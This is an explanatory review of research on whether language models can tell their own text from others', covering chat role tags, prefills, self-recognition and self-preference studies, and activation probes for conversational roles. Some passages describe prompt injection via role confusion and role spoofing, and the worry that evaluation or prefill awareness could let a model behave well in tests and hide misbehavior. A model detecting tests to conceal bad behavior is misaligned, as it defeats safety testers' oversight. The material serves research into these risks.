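# How Language Models Represent Whether They or Someone Else Wrote a Text

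## What authorship means for a language model, and how it is studied

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, software repeatedly picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the network. Much of the text in the sequence comes from people and other programs, but part of it is the model's own earlier output. Researchers have asked whether models can distinguish their own output from other text, what inside the network represents this distinction, and whether that representation affects what a model does.

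Whether a model can tell its own text from someone else's matters in practice. Companies use models to grade answers, including answers the same model wrote, and coding agents review code they have just written. Safety testers write text into a model's side of a conversation to see how it continues, and the test is less informative if the model can tell that it didn't write the text.

### One stream of tokens

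Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe a chat model's input as "a single continuous stream of tokens". The stream contains system instructions, user messages, web pages fetched by a tool, and the model's own reasoning and previous answers, one after another. The only formal mark of who is speaking is the role tag, a special token or short run of tokens that software places around each message.

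OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the format of its gpt-oss models, gives the example of a user who asks "What is 2 + 2?", receives an answer, and then asks "What about 9 / 2?" Before the model writes its second answer, it receives the conversation as one string. The string starts with a start-of-message marker, the word "user", a marker that opens the content, the first question, and an end-of-message marker. The model's earlier answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", comes next with the same markers, but with the word "assistant" and a label for text meant for the user in place of the word "user". The second question follows, formatted like the first. The string ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

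The network first produces the answer "2 + 2 = 4." as output and then receives it as input in slightly different form. OpenAI instructs developers to replace the token that ended the model's answer with the ordinary end marker and to remove the reasoning that preceded the answer. Reasoning that led to a tool call is kept, because the model still needs it when the tool's result arrives.

Chat formats differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models built on the same underlying network. One model's format puts markers around only the user's messages, while the other's has a marker for each speaker. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation lists four roles: system, user, assistant and one for tool output. OpenAI's format has five roles, ranked by authority (system, developer, user, assistant, tool), so a tag also determines whose instruction should prevail in a conflict.

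A tag does not show who actually wrote the text. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer by default sends the full conversation history with every request, and "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude," so the developer can write them. The network also keeps no separate record of which tokens it generated. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the computation at each position depends on the tokens up to that position, and a token the model sampled leads to the same computation as an identical token that somebody typed. A model that can tell the difference has to infer it from the text, for instance from how well each token matches the model's own predictions.

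Researchers call text *on-policy* when the model itself generated it in the given context, and *off-policy* when it came from elsewhere. A *prefill* is off-policy text that someone places in the model's own turn for the model to continue. Anyone can prefill an open-weight model by leaving off the marker that ends the assistant's message. Anthropic accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and its interface returns an error for later ones. Anthropic uses the term only for text in the last message of a request. Researchers often also use it for invented assistant turns earlier in the conversation, which remain possible with newer Claude models.

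A provider can check a text's origin without asking the model. On recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block of reasoning is tied to the model that produced it and to the system instructions, tools and messages that came before it. If a developer changes an earlier message, the block fails the check, and the interface either rejects the request or drops the block. The check covers only reasoning blocks, so it does not establish who wrote the ordinary assistant text around them.

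### Four senses of authorship

The "author" of a text can mean the role it is tagged with, the person or model that generated it, the writer whose style it resembles, or whoever the model says wrote it. All four agree in an ordinary conversation, which makes them easy to confuse, so experiments create cases where they differ.

| Text | Role tag | Actual generator | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer that returns unchanged | assistant | the model | the model's usual style |
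| A rival model's answer in the assistant turn | assistant | the rival | the rival's |
| The model's own essay in a user's request for a grade | user | the model | the model's usual style |
| A web page that imitates the model's reasoning | tool | an outsider | the model's reasoning style |
| The model's answer while it plays a pirate | assistant | the model | a pirate's |

The table leaves out the model's answer when asked whether it wrote the text, because a model might claim or disown the text in any row. The correct answer depends on what actually generated the text, which the model cannot look up, though it can see the tag and the style. A model that claimed everything in the assistant turn would be right about the pirate text and wrong about the rival's answer.

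Three measurements that sound alike concern different pairs of these senses. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) defines *self-recognition* as a model's ability to distinguish its outputs from texts by humans or other models. Experimenters measure it by comparing the model's answer with the actual generator. They either show the model two texts and ask which one it wrote (paired presentation) or show it one text and ask whether it wrote it (individual presentation). The paired form is easier because the model can compare the two texts.

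Models asked to grade texts, called judge models, show *self-preference*, the tendency to favor their own outputs over those of others. Researchers measure it by comparing a judge's ratings with who or what actually wrote each text. Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model can prefer text it generated without recognizing it as its own. They use "self" in an empirical sense and do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. Throughout the literature on authorship, "self-recognition" likewise carries no claim about consciousness.

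Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, study a third effect. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own, for instance by placing it in an earlier assistant turn instead of a user's message. Because the action stays the same, its quality can't explain the difference in ratings. Self-preference is harder to interpret, since a strong model may favor its own answers because they are better. Khullar and colleagues also separate explicit attribution, in which the prompt states who acted, from implicit attribution, in which only the placement of the text implies it.

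### Base models, post-trained models and the Assistant

It is somewhat unclear what the "self" in these terms could refer to. Developers first train a network to predict text from a huge corpus, which yields a *base model*. They then train it further on conversations, tasks and human feedback, which yields a *post-trained model*. Both still only continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face stresses. If a developer omits the tag that opens the assistant's turn, even a post-trained chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

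Post-training adds a default character, *the Assistant*. The writer Janus proposed in 2022 that a language model is a simulator that can continue the words of any character in its training data, and that the Assistant is merely the character that chat formatting calls up. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) propose that post-training may do more than add a character. During the first stage of training, a model is not exposed to the consequences of its own outputs, so training does not reward it for recognizing them. Post-training usually trains the model only on the Assistant's side of the conversation, and a model that produces those lines could benefit from representing that it is producing them.

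If the Assistant is one character among many, a model's judgment that it wrote a text should amount to a judgment that the Assistant would write such a text. If post-training creates something more than that character, a post-trained model should treat its own output differently from similar text by others, while its base model should not. Researchers therefore often run the same test on both models.

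### Reading and editing activations

Researchers can ask a model what it wrote, but its answer doesn't reveal the basis for that answer. To find the basis, they study the network's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. A transformer is a stack of layers. For every token, it keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*, which is several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so everything a layer passes on to later layers goes through the residual stream.

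A *probe* is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property from these vectors. In the usual linear form it multiplies each entry of the vector h by a learned weight, sums the products with a constant b, and converts the result to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To look for information about authorship, an experimenter collects activations on texts the model wrote and texts it did not, fits the probe's weights w on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but this does not show that the model uses that information or that the probe found the intended property. Ye and colleagues point out that role tags and style correlate perfectly in ordinary conversation data, so a probe trained to detect the user's tag may have learned to detect questions. To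 avoid this, they wrap identical passages of web text in each role tag in turn, so that only the tag differs.

A *steering vector* is a direction that an experimenter adds to the activations to change what a model does. One common way to find it is to average the activations over texts that have a property, average them over texts that lack it, and subtract. *Projecting out* is the opposite intervention: it removes from the activations whatever lies along a given direction. With h for the activations and v for a direction of length one, the two operations are:

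steering: h′ = h + αv

projecting out: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with a strength α of 3 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises that component to 5. Projecting v out of the original h removes the component and leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged, giving (0.8, −0.6).

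Steering shows that a direction *can* change behavior. Steering strongly enough along almost any direction will change something, so careful researchers also test random directions of the same length to check that the effect is specific to the chosen one. Researchers have reported such a direction for self-authorship in one of Meta's Llama models. Even a clean steering result doesn't show whether the model depends on that direction when nobody is steering it.

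Removing the direction tests more directly whether the model uses it. If the model can no longer pick out its own text but still writes fluently and answers unrelated questions as before, it relied on that direction to recognize its writing. If removal has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Surprise, perplexity and entropy

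A model's own text might also be more predictable to it than other text. Several explanations of self-recognition start from this idea and use three quantities. The first is the *surprise* of a token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A token with probability 0.97 has a surprise of about 0.03 nats, and one with probability 0.03 has a surprise of about 3.51.

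The *perplexity* of a text is the exponential of the average surprise of its tokens. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.97 and 0.03, the average surprise is about 1.08 nats and the perplexity is about 3. On average, each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

*Output entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before that token arrives:

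H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, so entropy, unlike surprise, does not depend on which token comes next. If one token has probability 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13 nats. Six equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 1.79 nats.

Entropy is also the average surprise a model should expect when the next token is sampled from its own distribution. Text from another source need not match this average, and often contains tokens to which the model assigned low probability. A network that only tracked recent surprise would therefore have a useful clue to whether it was reading its own output, even without a concept of authorship. The clue is fallible, because a passage the model memorized in training is also unsurprising. Much of the dispute over self-recognition is about whether it involves anything more than tracking surprise.

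### Locate, edit, monitor

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or deployed. The definition in the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) also requires the model to act on this knowledge. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) warned early, in *Taken out of context*, that a model could use such awareness to score well on safety tests and then take harmful actions after deployment. The part most relevant here is the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) call evaluation awareness in *EvalDetectBench*.

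Testers routinely rewrite an assistant's earlier answers, which users of an ordinary chat app cannot do, so altered text is a clue to the model that it is being tested. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines *prefill awareness* as the ability to tell inserted or altered assistant text from one's own. The paper warns that a model with this ability could hide bad behavior during a test. The model could also learn something about the safeguards around it, since some of them edit or replace the output of a model that its operators do not trust.

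This raises three questions. The first is whether researchers can find a representation of authorship inside a model that tracks who or what actually generated a text, not just its tag or style. The second is whether editing that representation reduces a judge model's bias toward its own text, and how much this harms its other abilities. The third is whether developers can monitor the representation as a sign of situational awareness.

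Monitoring a model's activations may show what asking it would not, because a model may represent something without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what models internally represent about being evaluated from what they express or do about it, and Li and colleagues treat the awareness models express as a lower bound on their actual awareness. An internal signal could reveal some of what models leave unexpressed, provided that it responds to authorship itself. A monitor that tracked style instead would flag a good imitation of the model's prose and miss the model's own words whenever it wrote in an unfamiliar style.

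## Whether models can recognize their own text

Researchers first tested self-recognition by asking models which texts they had written. Some early papers, from 2024 and 2025, reported clear self-recognition, while others found almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from how each experiment posed the question.

### Early evidence from news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small chat version of Llama 2, all now old models. They sampled 2,000 news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. Each model summarized the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then removed the most obvious clues by deleting opening phrases such as "Here are some highlights" and matching the punctuation to that of the human summaries.

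In the paired format, the model saw its own summary alongside one by a human or another model, and answered "1" or "2" to identify its own. Models often favor an option for its position, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Swapping the order reversed Llama 2's choices 89% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and GPT-4's 25%.

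Random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, while GPT-3.5 (0.54 and 0.48) and Llama 2 (about 0.51 on both) scored close to chance.

In the individual format, the score is the model's confidence that it wrote its own summary, divided by the sum of that confidence and its confidence that it wrote the other author's summary, so 0.5 again means no discrimination. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.71 against humans, 0.64 against Llama 2 and only 0.53 against GPT-3.5. In its raw answers, GPT-4 rarely labeled any summary as its own, even those it had written, while the other two models tended to label every summary as their own.

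The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on paired examples from 500 articles to output the correct digit. GPT-3.5's score rose to 0.90 on XSUM and 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail when trained and tested on the same dataset, and to between 0.74 and 0.76 on the dataset it had not seen. The researchers report accuracy above 90% for both models. The average scores in the paper's appendix roughly support this for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2, whose scores range from 0.45 to 0.79.

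### Does recognition cause self-preference?

Panickssery and colleagues also asked the models which summary they preferred. Among the fine-tuned models, those that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. For example, GPT-3.5's preference for its own XSUM summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90 after it was fine-tuned to recognize them.

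The researchers hypothesize that models prefer their own text because they recognize it, but acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove this. They tried to rule out some other explanations. If fine-tuning had improved a model's summaries, their quality could explain both its recognition and preference scores, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning might also shift both scores, so the researchers trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models' scores fell on the same line relating recognition to preference.

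They count this last result as support for their hypothesis, but it also suggests a simpler explanation. After training on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for self-preference on that dataset. Training on vowels gave 0.18 and 0.17. Neither task taught the model anything about authorship, yet it now consistently chose the other summary, both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which one it preferred. It may have kept choosing by length whatever the question was. Recognition training could carry over to preference in the same way, since both questions ask for a "1" or a "2" about the same pair of texts.

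The researchers also labeled each summary with its source, sometimes swapping the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail it only fell from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that stating an author changes a judge's scores even when the content is identical. So telling a judge that it wrote a text can affect its judgment, at least sometimes. But a label gives the judge information that it would otherwise have to infer, so these experiments can't show that unaided recognition has the same effect.

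*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) later found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and self-preference in cases where the preference was harmful. This makes the association more credible but does not establish its cause. The fine-tuning does show that training a judge to recognize its own text can also make it favor that text.

### Recognition or a judgment of quality?

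Both scores could also depend on how good a text seems to the model. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using a test modeled on banks' security questions. They asked ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, to write questions whose answers would reveal whether another copy of the same model was responding. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers discarded answers that named a model or its developer. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five answers.

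Some models picked their own answers more often than chance, and others much less often. With two options, chance is about 50%, so a score well below that means the model was systematically choosing the other model's answer. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Both results make sense if each model chose the answer it considered better. The models broadly agreed on whose answers to pick, and the resulting order resembled public rankings of ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception.

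Davidson and colleagues then asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, and the overall pattern stayed the same. The pattern weakened when the models saw answers to unrelated questions, which are harder to compare for quality. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may lead a model to equate "mine" with "best". This would also explain why the models agreed, since different companies' annotators probably like similar answers.

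Quality doesn't fully explain these results. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user before answering, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal. With answers capped at 100 words, Claude's accuracy was 82% with such a preamble and 62% with neither a preamble nor a refusal. These habits are clues to authorship, and a model that used them would be recognizing its own style. Even the 62% is hard to interpret, because a strong model that always picks the better answer will often pick its own.

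### Comparisons with human text

Human-written alternatives avoid the problem of choosing between similar models but make the task easier in another way. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of this kind. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test and describes its procedure. A model continues the first 128 characters of a text, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. In one task, the model identifies which of the two authors it is. In the other, it sees the pair as an example and then matches two new texts to the same two authors.

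*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the dataset's results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. Even a high score would need careful interpretation, because a model can match new texts to an example by style without knowing which style is its own. When the only alternative is human-written text, a model that can detect machine-written text will also pass, even if it can't tell its own writing from another model's.

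### Asking about one text at a time

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the most negative results. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, in two tasks. In one, it said whether it had written the text. In the other, it chose the author from a list of the ten models.

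Only a tenth of the texts were a model's own, so always answering "no" would give 90% accuracy. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none exceeded 90.0%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, so the researchers also report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the model's own texts that it claims):

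F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All F1 scores were below 30%. The invented examples below show why accuracy and F1 can differ so much. In each row, a model judges 100 of its own texts and 900 by others. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the two groups.

| Pattern of answers | "Yes" to own texts | "Yes" to others' texts | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
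| Nearly always "no" | 1 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 89.2% | 1.8% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% | 18.2% | 50% |
| Real but imperfect recognition | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 87% | 48% | 75% |

The model in the top row labels 1% of its own texts and 1% of everyone else's as its own, so its answers carry no information about authorship. It still gets 892 of 1,000 texts right, because it correctly labels 891 texts as written by others. The model in the bottom row is six times as likely to label a text as its own when it wrote the text, yet its accuracy is lower. F1 is also flawed, because a model can score 18.2% by labeling every text as its own, as the middle row shows. Even the highest scores in the study may therefore reflect little recognition.

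The models' actual answers were similarly skewed. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts and Gemini claimed most of the long ones. This also explains why average accuracy fell on longer texts. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would get by claiming every text.

The models did no better at naming the exact author. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model as the author of 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Giving the models the full list of candidates before the text made little difference.

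The models did not fail because they didn't know their own names. When Bai and colleagues asked the models who they were, nine identified their family every time, while GLM called itself Claude in half its answers. In the reasoning that some models wrote before answering, they often ranked GPT and Claude, and sometimes Gemini, above other models and attributed well-written text to them. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but the text came from Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model. In another case, GPT-5 rejected "GPT-5" as the answer because, according to its reasoning, GPT-5 had not been released yet.

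GPT-5 also tended to answer "no" to the yes-or-no question because it avoided claiming authorship without certainty. Such answers partly measure a model's willingness to claim a text, and Bai and colleagues note that companies may have trained their models not to make such claims. The results therefore show that these models did not reliably report authorship, but don't rule out that they had some usable information about it.

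### Finding a foreign edit

A model may do better when it can compare a passage with the text around it. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another model, or sometimes the same one, change part of it. The first model then had to find the changed part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied a lot with the pair of models. Changes were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

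This task is easier than judging a whole text in isolation, because most of the story shows the author's style. It is also weaker evidence of self-recognition, because any careful reader might notice a sentence that clashes with its neighbors, even without having written the story. An experimenter could separate the two abilities by giving the same edited stories to equally capable models that wrote none of the text. If the original author did better, it would be using something more than a break in style.

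### Why the results differ

These studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Source of the other text | Format | Type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Humans and other models | Paired and individual | Short news summaries |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | Humans | Paired | Continuations of a short opening |
| Davidson and colleagues | Other models | Choice of two, three or five | Answers to models' questions |
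| Bai and colleagues | Other models | Individual | Texts of about 100 or 500 words |
| Zhu and colleagues | An edit by the same or another model | Locating the edit | Stories |

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) varied some of these conditions within a single experiment in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. They tested up to 21 models per condition on summaries, general conversation, answers to sensitive questions and code. Models compared two texts or judged one, and the texts appeared either in a user's message or as earlier assistant turns. When models judged one text, the researchers told them in the prompt that half of the texts were their own, and gave equal weight to accuracy on the model's own texts and on other texts. A model that always says "no" therefore scores 50%, as it does for balanced accuracy in the invented examples above.

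Models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one at a time, and when the texts were in the user's message. Scores also varied more between models in these conditions. When comparing two texts in a user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored around 80% or more on all four types of text, while Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on several. Most models scored closer to 50% when they judged texts individually.

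St. Amand and colleagues then measured how much of this came from quality. They used Elo scores, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers in head-to-head votes. With paired texts in a user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points the judge had over the other author. The fitted accuracy against an equally rated author averaged 60%. On this trend, a typical judge would score about 75% against an author rated 100 points lower and 45% against one rated 100 points higher. It would seem to recognize its own text in one experiment and fail to in another, much as Davidson and colleagues saw.

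A difference in ratings can't explain the 60%. Of 23 model configurations, 21 had a fitted accuracy above 50% against an equal opponent, and for 17 of them the confidence interval excluded chance. In the individual format, the average was 54%. Elo is an imperfect measure of quality on a particular task, and the study did not control for length or correctness, so some of the remaining accuracy could come from differences in quality. Even so, many of these models probably had a weak ability to recognize their own text, and a few probably had a stronger one.

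The format affected models differently. Against equally rated authors, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 75% with paired texts to 51% with single ones, but GPT-4.1 rose from 53% to 60%. GPT-4.1 had done badly in Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no test, and the prompts are one likely reason for the difference. Telling a model that half the texts are its own should discourage it from answering "no" every time, and equal weighting removes the scoring advantage of doing so. The texts and competing authors also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

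How well a model recognizes its own text depends on whose text it is compared with. Panickssery and colleagues found that all three models they tested distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. Modern chat models share much of their training data and often learn from similar human preferences, which makes their writing harder to tell apart. A test against human text therefore can't replace a test against another model's text.

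Text length has no consistent effect on self-recognition. Longer texts could contain more clues, and GPT-4 did better on the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries than on single sentences. But Zhu and colleagues found that edits were harder to locate in longer stories. The models that Davidson and colleagues tested differed in how they responded to length, partly because longer answers strengthened their position biases.

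Bai and colleagues argue that recognition is too weak to be the main cause of self-preference. Their argument is more plausible when a judge rates one text at a time than when it compares two answers, as in many automated evaluations, because models recognize their own text best when comparing.

### Evidence from 2026

Several of these studies are recent, but they often tested older models. St. Amand and colleagues published in August 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the models in *AwarenessBench* are from the same years. Their results may understate what current models can do.

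Two other papers from 2026 suggest that models can now name a text's author better than they could in *Know Thyself?* In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a Claude model identified which model had written political analyses with an average F1 of 70.4%, where chance was 20%, without training for the task. It correctly identified 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. The paper treats the higher figure for Claude as evidence of self-recognition. It might also reflect a habit of answering "Claude" when in doubt, since these percentages don't count the texts by other models that Claude wrongly claimed as its own. A Llama model scored only about 24% on the same task, so the clues in the text were not obvious to every model.

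*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) covers models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It finds that frontier models can identify a human or AI author from a single text. If this extends to a model's own writing, judging one text at a time may no longer be the obstacle it was for GPT-4 and GPT-5. But skill at attributing texts in general is different from a special ability to recognize one's own. To show this special ability, a model would have to identify its own text better than it identifies other models' texts, and better than equally capable models identify its text.

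## How models mark who is speaking: probes for conversational roles

Probes read a model's activations directly, so their results don't depend on the model's self-reports. The best-studied probes predict a text's conversational role, which can be system, user, assistant, assistant reasoning or tool. A model constantly needs this information because it should follow a user's request but treat a web page as data.

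Identifying who is speaking is easy in principle. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer network could do it by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name that follows. This method would never fail, because ordinary message text can't contain real special tokens. However, trained models often seem to use a different method.

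### Training a probe on tags alone

Ye and colleagues trained their probe on identical web text under every role tag so that it wouldn't learn differences in style. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens and placed each one under all five tags, which gave 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens. A "tag" means everything the model's chat format requires to open or close a role, including role names and line breaks.

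A probe could still identify the role from position alone. Some models place their reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the final answer always follows a reasoning block, and a probe might measure only the distance from the start of that block. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length into the reasoning block and matching filler at the start of the sequences for other roles.

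They then ran the sequences through the model and recorded the activations at every token of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves. At each layer they fitted a probe that extends the two-way formula from the first section to several roles. Each role r has its own weights w_r and constant b_r, and the probe converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

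The probe gives a probability for every role at every token. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual name for the reasoning a model writes before it answers. "Userness", "assistantness" and "toolness" are the probabilities of other roles. They accepted a probe only if it classified new web text correctly and also worked on real conversations, which were absent from its training data. Tag and style match in real conversations, so success there doesn't show whether a probe responds to the tag or the style.

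### One conversation under three sets of tags

To separate the two, Ye and colleagues used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote the reasoning and the answers. They ran the conversation through the same model with its original tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside a single user message. The table shows the average probability that the probe assigned to each part's original role at a middle layer.

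| Part of the conversation | Original tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's final answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the original tags, the probe separated the roles well, giving average CoTness of only 3% for the user's questions and 5% for the final answers. The readings barely changed when the tags were removed, although a probe that detected only tags would have had nothing to detect. When everything was in the user's message, the reasoning still had 85% CoTness and only 2% userness.

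Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate representations for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning", and that style dominates when it conflicts with the tag. A style cue can be as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's chat format, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and becomes a different token from a "The" in mid-sentence. The token without the space was enough to raise CoTness strongly, while the ordinary one was not. The probability of the system role also depended on position, falling steadily the later a token came in the context, and inserting system tags did not raise it.

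### The same test on four models

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 conversations on each of four models. They kept the human-written messages and had each model write its own answers. They then moved each conversation from its correct tags into tool tags. The first two columns of figures give the userness of the users' messages, and the last two give the assistantness of the model's answers.

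| Model | User text, user tags | User text, tool tags | Answers, assistant tags | Answers, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The user text kept a userness of 76% to 88% under tool tags, and its toolness never exceeded 20%. This pattern held from early layers to late ones. The more strongly a probe assigned an instruction to the wrong role, the more often the model followed it.

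The tags still had some effect. Ye and colleagues describe them as "weak offsets" to the influence of style, but a small change in a percentage near 100 can be a large change in the odds. For gpt-oss-20b, the odds that user text belonged to the user fell from roughly 330 to 1 under the correct tags to about 7 to 1 under tool tags. For gpt-oss-120b, they fell only from about 7.5 to 1 to about 6 to 1. These odds are approximate because the published figures are averages over many tokens.

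Each model wrote all of the answers it was tested on, so the experiment cannot show whether a model represents its own answers differently from another model's. A high assistantness score shows only that a text resembles what usually appears in the assistant's turn, and another model's answer might score just as highly.

### Do style and tag share one feature?

Ye and colleagues claim that style and tag map to the same feature, but they add in a footnote that the two are the same "up to overlapping linear projections". This matters because two different changes to the activations can look identical to a probe that measures only one direction.

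Suppose the residual stream had two entries, and a reasoning tag added (1, 0) to it while reasoning style added (3, 4). Web text would expose a probe only to the tag's effect during training, so the probe would learn to measure the first entry. Its output would be 1 for the tag and 3 for the style, as if style were a stronger version of the same signal. But a later layer could apply the weights (0.8, −0.6), which give 0.8 for the tag and 0 for the style. The network could therefore still separate the tag from style, even though the probe confuses the two.

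The experiments therefore show that style and tag overlap along the direction the probe learned, but the model may still represent the tag separately elsewhere. A more direct test would pair every style with every tag and train a probe to identify the tag regardless of style. If that probe failed on new text, the case for a single shared feature would be much stronger.

A probe's training data affects what it can detect. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole artificial conversations instead of single messages, to judge whether each token was part of a tool's output. The best probes were trained on conversations made of random tokens, which have no style. They detected cases where a model had treated tool output as a user's message, with very few false alarms, and outperformed the best of more than 100 versions of the single-message probe. The software that runs a model always has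 a record of each message's true role, so any disagreement with the probe can serve as a warning.

Edelman and colleagues also found that style does not dominate in every model. They asked models whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one set of conversations, a message in one role contained text typical of another, so its content was misleading. In a second set, the messages contained random web text, which gave no clue to the speaker, but their formatting suggested the wrong one. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when the content was misleading but often wrong when the formatting was. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading formatting.

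A likely reason is that several methods of tracking roles work equally well on ordinary conversations, so training doesn't force a model to learn the reliable one. Edelman and colleagues illustrated this by training a two-layer network on artificial conversations. After seeing only normal examples, the network relied on content to identify roles. Further training on examples with misleading content made it rely on formatting instead, but it still did not distinguish real special tokens from ordinary text that resembled them.

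Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their result is good evidence that style dominates the probe readings in those models, but weaker evidence about the largest commercial models. Outsiders cannot read the activations of those larger models, and the answers they give suggest that each uses a different mix of cues.

### Identical text in the assistant's turn

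If style usually outweighs the tag, the tag's effect should be easiest to see in text with no particular style. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this with 25 open-weight models. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens each, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions. They presented each description as an assistant message, a user message and a system message.

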